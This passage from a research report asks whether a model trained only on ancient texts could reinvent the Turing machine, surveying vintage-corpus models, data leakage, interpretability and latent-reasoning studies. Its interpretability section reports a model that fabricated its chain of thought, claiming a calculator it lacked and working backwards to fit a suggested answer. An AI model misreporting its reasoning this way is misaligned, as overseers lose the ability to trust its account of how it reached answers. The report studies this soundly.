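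Judges are another weak point. Block recalls a simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and giving stock replies, such as a question about fathers when someone mentioned a father. Weizenbaum's secretary still asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. A judge who knows Turing's paper could similarly read far too much into a remark about endless scrolls. Block points out that judges can also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems odd. For example, they might reject a valid 5th-century definition because it is all about wax tablets and obedient slaves. Running the proposed tables by hand avoids both mistakes, at least for the parts of an answer that have a definite result.

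The most direct test of reasoning is to change a premise. Suppose the model has argued that no scribe can decide, for every table, whether a scribe following it will ever stop. The tester now says that the strip has exactly ten squares and nobody can add more. With three symbols and two states, there are 10 × 2 × 3¹⁰, or 1,180,980, possible combinations of position, state and strip contents. A scribe who is still working after that many steps must have repeated a combination and will never stop. Another scribe with more paper can therefore decide the question. A model that has only learned to call such questions undecidable will get this wrong. If the tester instead says that the scribe uses red ink, the model's original answer should stay the same.

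### A protocol for the Turing machine test

Before training the model, the testers would publish their prompts, the number of attempts at each and the rules for marking answers. The prompts would use only words and ideas found in the corpus. They would range from giving no hint to giving nearly the whole answer, and each attempt would start a new conversation so that no hint carried over.

| Level | What the prompt supplies | What a success would suggest |
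|---|---|---|
| 0 | A request to pose and answer a new question about calculation or proof | The model found both the question and the concept |
| 1 | Euclid's subtraction method, multiplication with rods and some of Pāṇini's rules, with a request to say what they share | It could generalise from known procedures when asked |
| 2 | The question of whether some task is beyond every possible procedure | It saw that an answer needs a definition of "procedure", and found one |
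| 3 | The same question, with advice to consider what a scribe can see, remember and write | It could carry out Turing's analysis under direction |
| 4 | The strip, the signs and one worked table | It could use the concept, for example to invent a universal machine |
| 5 | All of that and the universal machine | It could find the proof that some questions are undecidable |

The testers would then try every definition the model proposed on the same new problems, including some with changed or irrelevant premises. They would also need a comparison model trained on the same corpus without its mathematics, logic and grammar. If that model did equally well at level 3, the prompt would probably be supplying most of the answer. The testers could also give the prompts to a modern model that knows Turing's work, to check that a correct answer in ancient vocabulary would be marked correct under their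 rules.

Success at level 0 would be remarkable, while success at level 5 would be closer to solving a hard exercise. If the model failed at level 2 but often succeeded at level 3, we would learn that its difficulty was in thinking to study the scribe. The number of attempts limits what failure can show. Even with no successes in a thousand attempts, the model's true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%.

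### Tracing answers to documents

Researchers can also look past a model's behaviour and ask which training documents an answer depended on. The exact way to find out is to remove a document, train the model again and see how the answer changes. Doing this for every document would take far too long, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. In the usual form,

influence = gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d.

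Here g_d measures how the penalty on the document changes as the model's weights change, and gₐ does the same for the answer. H measures how sharply the average penalty curves around the trained weights. The score is high when a weight change that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions were about things such as the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics: two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

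For the factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, Ruis and colleagues found the answer there only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The influential documents for these questions tended to show a method instead. Code or formulas for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers were different.

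The researchers could examine only a sample of 2.5 billion tokens, so the documents that mattered most for reasoning might have been too rare to appear in it. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample contained answers to steps in 13 of the 20 two-step sums, and the documents with those answers had little influence. The shared influence mostly disappeared when they tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Some of the shared influence that remained in the real questions seems to come from how documents lay out their steps.

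This is good evidence that the models were not simply looking up answers to these sums, but weaker evidence against recombination, which would also spread influence over many documents. The models were applying methods found in their training documents, and no 5th-century document explains how to define a procedure in general.

It is also unclear how far influence scores can be trusted. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a corpus, then retrained them without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. They compared the results to see which abilities came from those sentences, and checked whether the influence method gave those sentences high scores. The high-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. The formula for the scores also assumes that training has reached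 a true minimum, which it rarely does, and it can miss the combined effects of groups of documents.

Group effects matter because a model can learn from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment in which Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a corpus. Models trained on the remaining text still learned the pattern from related phrases. A list of individual documents would not explain such a result very well.

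A 5th-century model's corpus would be small enough to make some retraining affordable, so testers could remove all of Pāṇini, or all of Euclid, and see whether the model still produced the invention. This would show which texts the model needed, but not whether it had reasoned from them or merely reused their phrasing.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can study how a model uses what it has learned by examining its internal activity while it answers. Lindsey and colleagues did this with circuit tracing. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, built from 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea. They traced how the features affected one another, then tested the result by changing the same features in the original model.

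The researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The tracing showed that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is the changed-premise test applied inside the model, to a step it never wrote down. The model also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut was working alongside the two-step inference.

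A model's written chain of thought is unreliable evidence of how it reached its answer. In one problem, the model did work out the square root of 0.64. But when another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, it claimed to have used a calculator that it did not have. When the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4, the model worked backwards. The step after the cosine was to multiply by 5, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. Changing the suggested answer changed the working to match.

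Lindsey and colleagues say they found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* explains that the method traces steps in a stand-in model, which only approximates the real one.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a larger study of unspoken steps, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the internal direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to say that word later. They used these directions to read and change the concepts the model was using. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changed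 the answer from 8 to 6.

Over 50 such two-step questions, swaps of this kind produced the appropriate new answer 54% of the time in the smallest of three models and 70% in the other two. The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the direction for "spider" simply contains some of the direction for "8". Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as it should if the model uses the animal to find the number.

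They also suppressed the most active of these directions. Strong suppression reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero, but had little effect on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. On school mathematics problems, the models performed much better under suppression when they could write out their working, probably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

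The study also found evidence that a model can write in a language without using its internal label for it. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal label for Spanish with the one for French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In other tests, a single swap from France to China changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Similar swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

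If many different tasks drew on one internal representation of "procedure" in this way, that would be impressive evidence that a 5th-century model had the concept and not just a phrase. But apart from some extensions to longer phrases, the method finds only ideas that correspond to single tokens in the vocabulary, and a concept that no ancient author had would have no word of its own. The experiments also show only that one step depends on another. They don't show that either step was new, because they concern spiders, states and capitals, which the models' training texts describe at length.

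A model would probably also need hundreds of lines of written working to invent something, whereas most of these experiments trace how it produces a few words. Testers could try the same kind of swap in the written working. They could change one line, such as the one stating how many squares a scribe can see at once, let the model continue from there, and check whether the later lines change as they should.

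## Models trained only on old text

Several groups have trained models only on old text, with cutoffs between 1875 and 1930, but nobody seems to have trained one on 5th-century text alone. The existing models show that it is hard to keep later knowledge out and that a useful model needs a lot of text.

### Proposals for the test

Evans's talk *Vintage Large Language Models* considers training cutoffs from 2019 back to AD 200. Researchers could test whether a model with a cutoff of 1600 can reinvent Newton's laws or probability theory. Evans also suggests training a model on both Western and Chinese texts, because each civilisation had books that readers in the other never saw. Researchers could compare this model with models trained on one tradition alone to find out what the combination adds. They might also test whether a model trained on both Euclid and Pāṇini is better able to invent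 the Turing machine than models trained on only one of them.

Even a perfectly dated corpus would reflect the interests of later readers, because people preserve the texts they care about. Evans calls this a "shadow of the future". Ancient sources credit the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus with more than 300 books on logic, none of which survives complete, while Euclid's *Elements* survives because teachers kept using it. In this case, the selection probably makes the test harder, since the lost logic was closer to Turing's subject than most of what later readers kept.

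Hassabis proposed his 1911 test for general relativity at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He thinks it would be a good test for general AI, according to *Can AI Achieve an "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthrough?* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*.

A 1911 cutoff makes the task easier than it sounds. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and the link between acceleration and gravity in 1907, so a corpus that included German journals would contain both. Zahavy thinks language models cannot make the leap to that link. A model trained on this corpus would still have to find the equations of general relativity, which Einstein didn't reach until 1915, but it would already have the physical idea. A 1904 cutoff would test Zahavy's claim much better.

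*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general procedure for testing models on past breakthroughs such as relativity, evolution and quantum mechanics. The people running the test answer a request for an experiment only if scientists of the period could have done that experiment. This is a sensible way to supply measurements that the corpus lacks, though a test on the Turing machine could leave it out.

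### A model from 1930 learns to program

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of text from English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web.

Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were about equal on basic language understanding and work with numbers. Bad transcription probably explains part of the remaining gap, because the software that reads scans of old pages often produces near-gibberish. For the same amount of computation, models trained on such transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.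 Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

On questions from the period itself, talkie does better than its twin. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930 to test whether models gave right answers a higher probability than wrong ones. On questions of knowledge and inference, some from old textbooks, talkie scored 44.0% and its twin 34.1%. When models had to write their own answers, those trained only on old text could not compete with commercial ones.

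Levine and colleagues also tested whether a model that had never read about digital computers could learn to program one. They showed it a few short functions in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write a new one. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. Vintage models solved far fewer problems than their modern twins, though larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

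In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. It did this correctly by copying the first function and changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

That may be right, but the evidence is weak. A model that copied the example with small random changes would also produce the minus sign occasionally, and it had 100 attempts. A code with two operations would be a stronger test. If the encoder first reverses the message and then moves the first letter five places, the decoder has to undo the second operation before the first, so changing one character would not be enough.

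The programming test also gives the model more help than the thought experiment does. A prompt full of Python functions already shows that people can write procedures in an exact notation, which is much of what a 5th-century model would have to work out. Success would be evidence that a model can learn a new formal language from a few examples, as in the later levels of the protocol for the Turing machine test.

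Nobody, including Levine and colleagues, seems to have reported a result so far for the test on Turing's 1936 paper. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a model comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest models of its kind, so the bigger model had probably not been released by then.

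### GPT-1900 and the light quantum

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to running Hassabis's test. *Nature* discussed his attempt in a September 2026 feature, and *Nature: AI Reborn in 1900* (2026), an article on NetEase by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives many of the details.

Hla's model, GPT-1900, has 3.3 billion parameters. Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens from books and newspapers published before 1900, then on another 290 million tokens from more than 2,600 historical works of physics and other sciences. Hla deleted any document that mentioned Einstein, quantum mechanics or the theory of relativity, and removed modern prefaces and footnotes. Hla then gave the model problems that had led physicists to the light quantum, special relativity and general relativity.

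The light quantum was Einstein's explanation of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Below a certain frequency, even very bright light releases no electrons. Above it, brighter light releases more electrons, while higher-frequency light gives each electron more energy. This is puzzling if light is a continuous wave, because a brighter wave should give each electron more energy. In 1905 Einstein proposed that light delivers its energy in separate packets, each with an energy proportional to the light's frequency.

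Hla's prompt stated all these facts and listed the usual assumptions of the time, so the model only had to say which assumption was wrong and suggest a replacement. Some of the facts were established after the corpus ends. Philipp Lenard reported in 1902 that brighter light does not give the electrons more energy, and precise measurements of the effect of frequency came after Einstein's paper. Hla had good reason to supply these measurements, but choosing the decisive ones and setting them beside the faulty assumption was a large part of the discovery. For general relativity, Hla again supplied part of the discovery by giving the model Einstein's thought experiment about a closed box, which is the leap in Zahavy's account.

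In one answer, GPT-1900 suggested that light is not continuous but consists of many separate parts with different frequencies. Hla called this a flash of intuition. The answer resembles Einstein's proposal, but it also resembles a much older one in Isaac Newton's *Opticks*, which was among Hla's physics texts. *Opticks* suggests that rays of light are small bodies and that bodies of different sizes produce different colours. A model could turn that suggestion into GPT-1900's answer by replacing a few words.

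A follow-up question about how the energy of the fastest electrons depends on the light's frequency could help separate the two explanations. If each packet's energy is proportional to its frequency, their energy should rise linearly with frequency, at the same rate for every metal. A model that had understood its own suggestion might be able to work this out, but one that had only reworded Newton would have no basis for the answer.

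GPT-1900 failed at most of the physics problems, and Hla does not claim that it rediscovered anything. Hla accepts that its best answers may be only plausible phrases joined together. Zhang Jiaxin reports that its flashes of insight led to no further results and that it was mostly imitating the language of old texts. A remark about separate parts of light is only weak evidence of reasoning, like the vague remark about a clerk in the earlier calculation of odds.

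According to the NetEase article, versions of Claude also wrote example questions and answers for GPT-1900's post-training, and modern models marked its answers during reinforcement learning. Hla filtered the examples for modern knowledge, but acknowledged in the project's log that using modern models makes it hard to call the experiment uncontaminated. The marking is the more serious problem, because a model trained on text about Einstein's discoveries may give higher marks to answers that sound like him.

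### Moving the Earth by accident

The astronomy experiment mentioned at the start of the report went back further, to texts from before Copernicus. De Bernardis (2026), in *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, could not find enough of them in English to train even a small model, so the experiment began with 2,851 general works from Project Gutenberg, an online library. Many of these works were fairly recent. De Bernardis filtered out passages about the Earth's orbit, Copernicus, Galileo and similar subjects, and trained a model with 110 million parameters on the rest. De Bernardis then made a second version by training this model further on works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*.

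Each version continued 112 openings 15 times, producing 1,680 passages. Many of the openings concerned facts that both systems of astronomy have to explain, such as why Mars sometimes seems to go backwards. Claude Haiku 4.5, a modern model, labelled the passages and found that 5.7% of those from the version trained on old astronomy mentioned the Earth moving. One included the words "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center". The text around them made little sense, and Haiku rated about 94% of all the passages as only partly coherent.

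De Bernardis concludes that if the filters worked, the model must have produced such statements by recombination. Comparing the two versions gives a reason to doubt the filters. The version not yet trained on any astronomy mentioned a moving Earth more often, in 8.3% of its passages. If the statements came from inference about the planets, training on Ptolemy should have made them more common. They may instead have come from stray remarks about the turning Earth in recent novels that the filters missed. The old astronomy texts also contain the idea. Ptolemy describes the view that the Earth rotates in order to reject it, and Aristotle reports that the Pythagoreans believed the Earth moves.

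A moving Earth would not be much of a discovery on its own either. The useful idea is that Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, and none of the published examples comes close to that. The model's output also reproduced the cautious style of a medieval scholar but rarely the theory. After the training on astronomy, only 1.9% of its passages clearly put a still Earth at the centre, while the share with no definite position rose from 41% to 54%.

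In the second phase, De Bernardis used the same astronomy texts to further train Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters that wrote much better. This phase cannot test discovery, because Qwen had already learned modern astronomy in its original training, and further training does not reliably erase what a model has learned. If it had proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun, it could have been repeating something from its original training.

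Qwen became more likely to answer as an ancient astronomer would. The share of its answers that put the Earth at the centre rose from about 8% to 15%, mainly because it made more use of premodern explanations involving spheres and epicycles. Among the answers that used these explanations, the share with a central Earth hardly changed. Developers could probably make a present-day model sound like a 5th-century author in the same way, but it would still be a modern model.

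### How later knowledge gets in

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present the most careful study of leakage so far in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters with a 1913 cutoff, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 onwards. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and the names of modern editors from the text. They also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because an existing one would have contained modern words.

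They then tested for leakage with a list of 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One measure is surprise, the penalty from pre-training divided by the length of the text:

surprise = −log₂ P(description of the event) / number of bytes in the description.

A byte is roughly one letter, so a 100-letter description with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Average surprise for the vintage models began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher for later events, while for a modern model it stayed flat.

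A few leaked facts can go unnoticed in the average, so Luo and colleagues also described individual events and asked the models to explain them. The table shows how often the answers contained correct information that was not in the question.

| Model | Cutoff | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, after post-training | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
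| TypewriterLM, after post-training | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, after post-training | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The zero for TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on texts from 19th-century London, is almost no evidence of whether later text leaked into its training data. The model could hardly describe events from before its cutoff either, so it would probably have failed on later ones even if its corpus had included them. As vintage models improve, any leakage will become easier to detect from their answers.

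For talkie, 0.9% is about nine events out of 1,025. A few may be good guesses, since the question describes the event. But talkie could describe only about half the events that should have been in its training data, so for every leaked event it could describe, there was probably at least one more that it couldn't. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

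Two of the facts that leaked into TypewriterLM were the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to periodicals that the library catalogue dated by their first issue, so decades of later volumes had passed the filter.

An ancient corpus can also contain later text. A catalogue dates a work by its author, but the text in a digital library comes from a modern edition, with an editor's punctuation and notes. Standard editions of *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese textbook from about the 1st century AD, also include comments that Li Chunfeng and other scholars added in the 7th century. Those comments would do little harm in a test about Turing, but a modern editor's remark about algorithms could ruin it. Testers would therefore need questions about the history of mathematics and computing as well as a list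 of historical events.

### How much ancient text survives

There is no standard count of surviving text from before the year 500, and scholars cannot date many works precisely, especially in Sanskrit. The figures below are rough estimates, and any could be wrong by a factor of two. Each Chinese character counts as one word, and languages with long, heavily inflected words get more tokens per word.

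| Language | Words, in millions | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 60 | 90 |
| Latin | 20 | 30 |
| Chinese | 25 | 25 |
| Sanskrit | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 115 | 165 |

Even with the total rounded up to 200 million tokens, Talkie's corpus is 1,300 times as large. Much of the ancient text also has little to do with the subject. Augustine alone left about five million words of Latin, most of it theology, while the surviving works of all the Greek mathematicians probably total only one or two million words.

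In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more training text. Their results suggest about 20 tokens for each parameter, which is exactly talkie's ratio. For the ancient corpus,

200 million tokens ÷ 20 tokens per parameter = 10 million parameters.

That is a very small model. De Bernardis's model had eleven times as many parameters and could seldom finish a coherent paragraph.

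| Model | Tokens in the corpus | Parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 260 billion | 13 billion | 20 |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion | 7.24 billion | 7.5 |
| GPT-1900 | 22 billion | 3.3 billion | 6.7 |
| A 5th-century model | 0.2 billion | 0.01 billion | 20 |

The ratio is a guide to using computing power efficiently, and developers can depart from it. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on about two and a half passes through their corpus, which brought it close to 20 tokens per parameter. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as fresh text, and that further passes help less and less. Four passes over the ancient corpus would support a model with about 40 million parameters, much smaller than De Bernardis's.

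With present methods, we would learn very little from the most literal form of the thought experiment. Developers could train the model in a day, but it would fail because it could barely write. It would almost never take even one step towards Turing's definition, so reinforcement learning would have almost nothing to reward. Its failure would not show that the ancient texts lack the material for the idea.

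People learn far more than models do from far less text. By early adolescence a child has heard or read about 100 million words, roughly the size of the ancient corpus, and Turing had certainly not read 260 billion. Children also see and handle things, and evolution may have given them some of what a model has to learn from text. Still, the comparison suggests that the obstacle is how models currently learn, and that the ancient corpus could be large enough with better methods.

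One advantage of a small corpus is that people can check it. At 250 words a minute, one person could read the ancient corpus's 115 million words in about four working years, so a team of specialists could search all of it for modern notes. At the same speed, one person would need nearly 7,000 working years to read talkie's corpus.

### Enlarging the corpus

The most direct remedy for the shortage of ancient text is to paraphrase it. To reach talkie's 260 billion tokens, a developer would need about 1,300 versions of every ancient text. If a modern model wrote them, modern knowledge could easily slip in. *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests that a weaker model trained only on clean old text could write the paraphrases for a better one. That may work for a cutoff of 1900, because much more text is available. But a model trained only on ancient text, with 10 million parameters, would write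 mostly nonsense, which the next model would then learn.

A developer could instead let a modern model write but restrict the words it can use. Luo and colleagues did this for the example dialogues in TypewriterLM's post-training. Every word of an answer had to come from a particular old passage or from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected any answer that broke the rule. Other developers could apply the same rule to paraphrases.

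Such a rule keeps out modern words more reliably than modern ideas. The earlier description of a scribe with a strip of squares defines a Turing machine in words that any 5th-century reader knew, so a modern model could write it under a rule that only required ancient vocabulary. Requiring each paraphrase to use only words from its source passage is much safer, because few passages contain all the words the description needs. Even then, a modern model might emphasize or connect ideas in ways that would not have occurred to an ancient reader.

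Translating everything into one language would also make it easier for a small model to connect Euclid's work with Pāṇini's. A small model that reads Greek, Latin, Chinese and Sanskrit has to spread its limited capacity over four languages, and it may never make that connection. But a modern translation can introduce modern ideas, for instance by calling Pāṇini's code names "variables". De Bernardis, who relied on English translations, also had to filter out the translators' notes.

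A model could in principle learn to translate from ancient translations alone. The Bible exists in both Greek and Latin, and by AD 500 Buddhist monks had translated many Indian works into Chinese. Very few texts link the first pair of languages to the second. In the 3rd century BC the Indian emperor Ashoka had some of his edicts translated into Greek at Kandahar, in present-day Afghanistan, but the surviving pieces are short and contain nothing about grammar or geometry. A clean model might therefore learn to translate between Greek and Latin, and between Sanskrit and Chinese, and still have trouble connecting Euclid's geometry with Pāṇini's grammar.

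Another option is to use artificial exercises to teach the model to reason. A program can generate any number of them, and they would contain no facts about history. But exercises in following lists of rules would give the model practice with the notion it is supposed to discover, and the more they helped, the harder it would be to attribute any discovery to the ancient texts.

Post-training is easier to keep free of later ideas. Dialogues by Plato and Lucian could serve as training examples, and Luo and colleagues used Lucian's among theirs. *The Nine Chapters* contains 246 problems, each with an answer, so a program could reward a model for correct solutions without using any later mathematics. This could make the model better at calculation, but it would not reward the model for asking what all calculations have in common.

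Evans also considers training one model on text from every period, with a date on each document, and then asking it to write as if in a chosen year. That would solve the shortage of text, because the model could learn from modern documents how to write and reason. But its training data would also include Turing's paper, and Evans accepts that this would not be a true vintage model.

A small clean model could still be useful if testers measured how surprising a text is to it instead of waiting for it to invent something. Evans suggests doing this with a vintage model and a later text, such as the first paper on special relativity. Testers could translate the description of the scribe into 5th-century Greek, along with versions in which one detail makes the method useless, such as a scribe who forgets the remembered word after every step. If the working version were consistently less surprising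 to the model than broken versions of similar length and wording, the ancient corpus would contain some trace of what makes a procedure work. The test would not require the model to write a paragraph, though a model with 10 million parameters might well show no difference.

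## Controlled experiments on inference beyond the examples

A vintage model may answer well because later text leaked into its corpus, or badly because the corpus was too small. Researchers can remove most of this doubt by inventing the facts or rules. They then know what the model was given, and can ask for something that follows from that material but doesn't appear in it.

Inference is hard to test with real facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find the year and then the host, or it could answer "United States" just because it has often seen that name near Johansson's. Questions about an invented person born in an invented town avoid this shortcut.

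### A city that no document names

The purest case of inference beyond the training data is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that are scattered across its training data and absent from the prompt. Evans (2023), in *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, describes two ways this could happen. The model might recall the facts one after another while producing its answer, without writing them down, or it might already have combined them during training. Evans argued that if models were bad at both, they would know only what people had written and what the models could derive in a chain of thought.

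In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this using cities whose names were replaced with codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which means they briefly trained the existing model further, on thousands of short exchanges. Each exchange gave only the distance or direction between a coded city and a known one. For example, one put City 50337 about 16,900 km from Sydney.

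A single distance places the city on a circle around Sydney. A second distance usually narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third shows which is correct. The documents therefore identify the city only when combined. To rule out easy solutions, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added random errors to the distances.

Code names stood for five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), with 5,045 training examples for each. When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time on average. The models also gave the correct typical local food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. Nothing in the fine-tuning data mentioned food or asked for a city's name.

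The same models were worse at estimating the hidden city's distance to nearby cities, even though anyone who knows that City 50337 is Paris can say roughly how far it is from Brussels. The researchers suspect that the models had trouble producing distances unlike those in their training data. Whatever the reason, a model could evidently use a conclusion to answer one kind of question but not another.

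Treutlein and colleagues also tested whether a model could infer hidden arithmetic functions. Each training document gave one input and one output of a function with a meaningless name, and the model later had to write the function's definition in Python. It wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, and even for unusual ones such as x + 883. It did poorly on functions that both multiply and add. When it had to apply one hidden function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points.

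In the interview *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Evans recalls informally asking alignment researchers beforehand whether the experiments would work, and they said no for most of the results. The success is therefore evidence that a model can infer from its training a consequence that no author stated. However, the models had already learned about Paris and about adding 14 before the experiment, so they only had to find which existing concept fitted the evidence, without forming a new one.

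One of the tasks came a little closer to introducing a concept. The researchers chose two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and used one or the other to produce each training document. The functions had no names, and nothing in the documents suggested that there were two of them. The fine-tuned models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to identify the pair of functions, they did better than the baseline but still poorly, even though the question was multiple choice and the options included the right answer.

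Later experiments found similar effects on behaviour. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could describe its own code as insecure. Another model, trained to give 19th-century names for birds, began to act in general as if it belonged to the 19th century. The models again seem to have matched their training to a category they already had. A model trained on ancient texts might similarly put Euclid's subtraction method and multiplication with counting rods under "things a pupil learns to do". These experiments give no evidence that it would create and define a new category.

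### Facts that do not join

Much simpler inferences can fail completely. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model, a version of GPT-3, gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the training facts put the name first and the model was then prompted with the description, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random one.

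GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the names appeared in the training data. When the prompt included the fact, GPT-4 could easily reverse it.

Not every sentence can be reversed. "A whale is a mammal" does not imply that a mammal is a whale, so a model that reversed every sentence it read would also make mistakes. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by the inverse of each relation, such as "child of" for "parent of".

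*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports that changing the training data is enough to overcome the reversal curse, even in a model with a single layer. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined another remedy, in which the model learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. This worked only if the training made the model predict the name it would later have to supply. Even then, the model seemed to store the fact as two separate entries, one for each direction, rather than as a single representation.

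Joining two facts is closer to the thought experiment, since Euclid and Pāṇini appear in a 5th-century corpus in separate books that never mention each other. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", always placing the two facts in separate documents. They then asked the models where Russ's spouse was born. The fine-tuning data included 450 sets of facts with worked two-step answers, and the test used 243 other sets.

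All four models, including GPT-4o, had learned the individual facts. They answered the two-step questions well when they could write out the intermediate name, but their accuracy was no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. Extra training to make the model represent the intermediate name internally did not help, and neither did forcing it to store the first fact in an earlier layer than the second.

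Putting both facts in the same document or in the prompt did help, as did pairing an invented fact with one the model had learned in pre-training. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, a model could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. Its accuracy on such questions was only about 20%, but the researchers had ruled out shortcuts.

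Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns the first fact, and to use "Hay" as an input when it learns the second. These may be different internal patterns that cannot substitute for each other. Writing the name down solves the problem by turning the output into an input. Earlier research supports part of this explanation. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the intermediate item correctly but then don't use it in their later layers.

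Newer models do much better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium (37, so 1937). Without writing out their reasoning, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, and every model was at or near chance on four-step questions.

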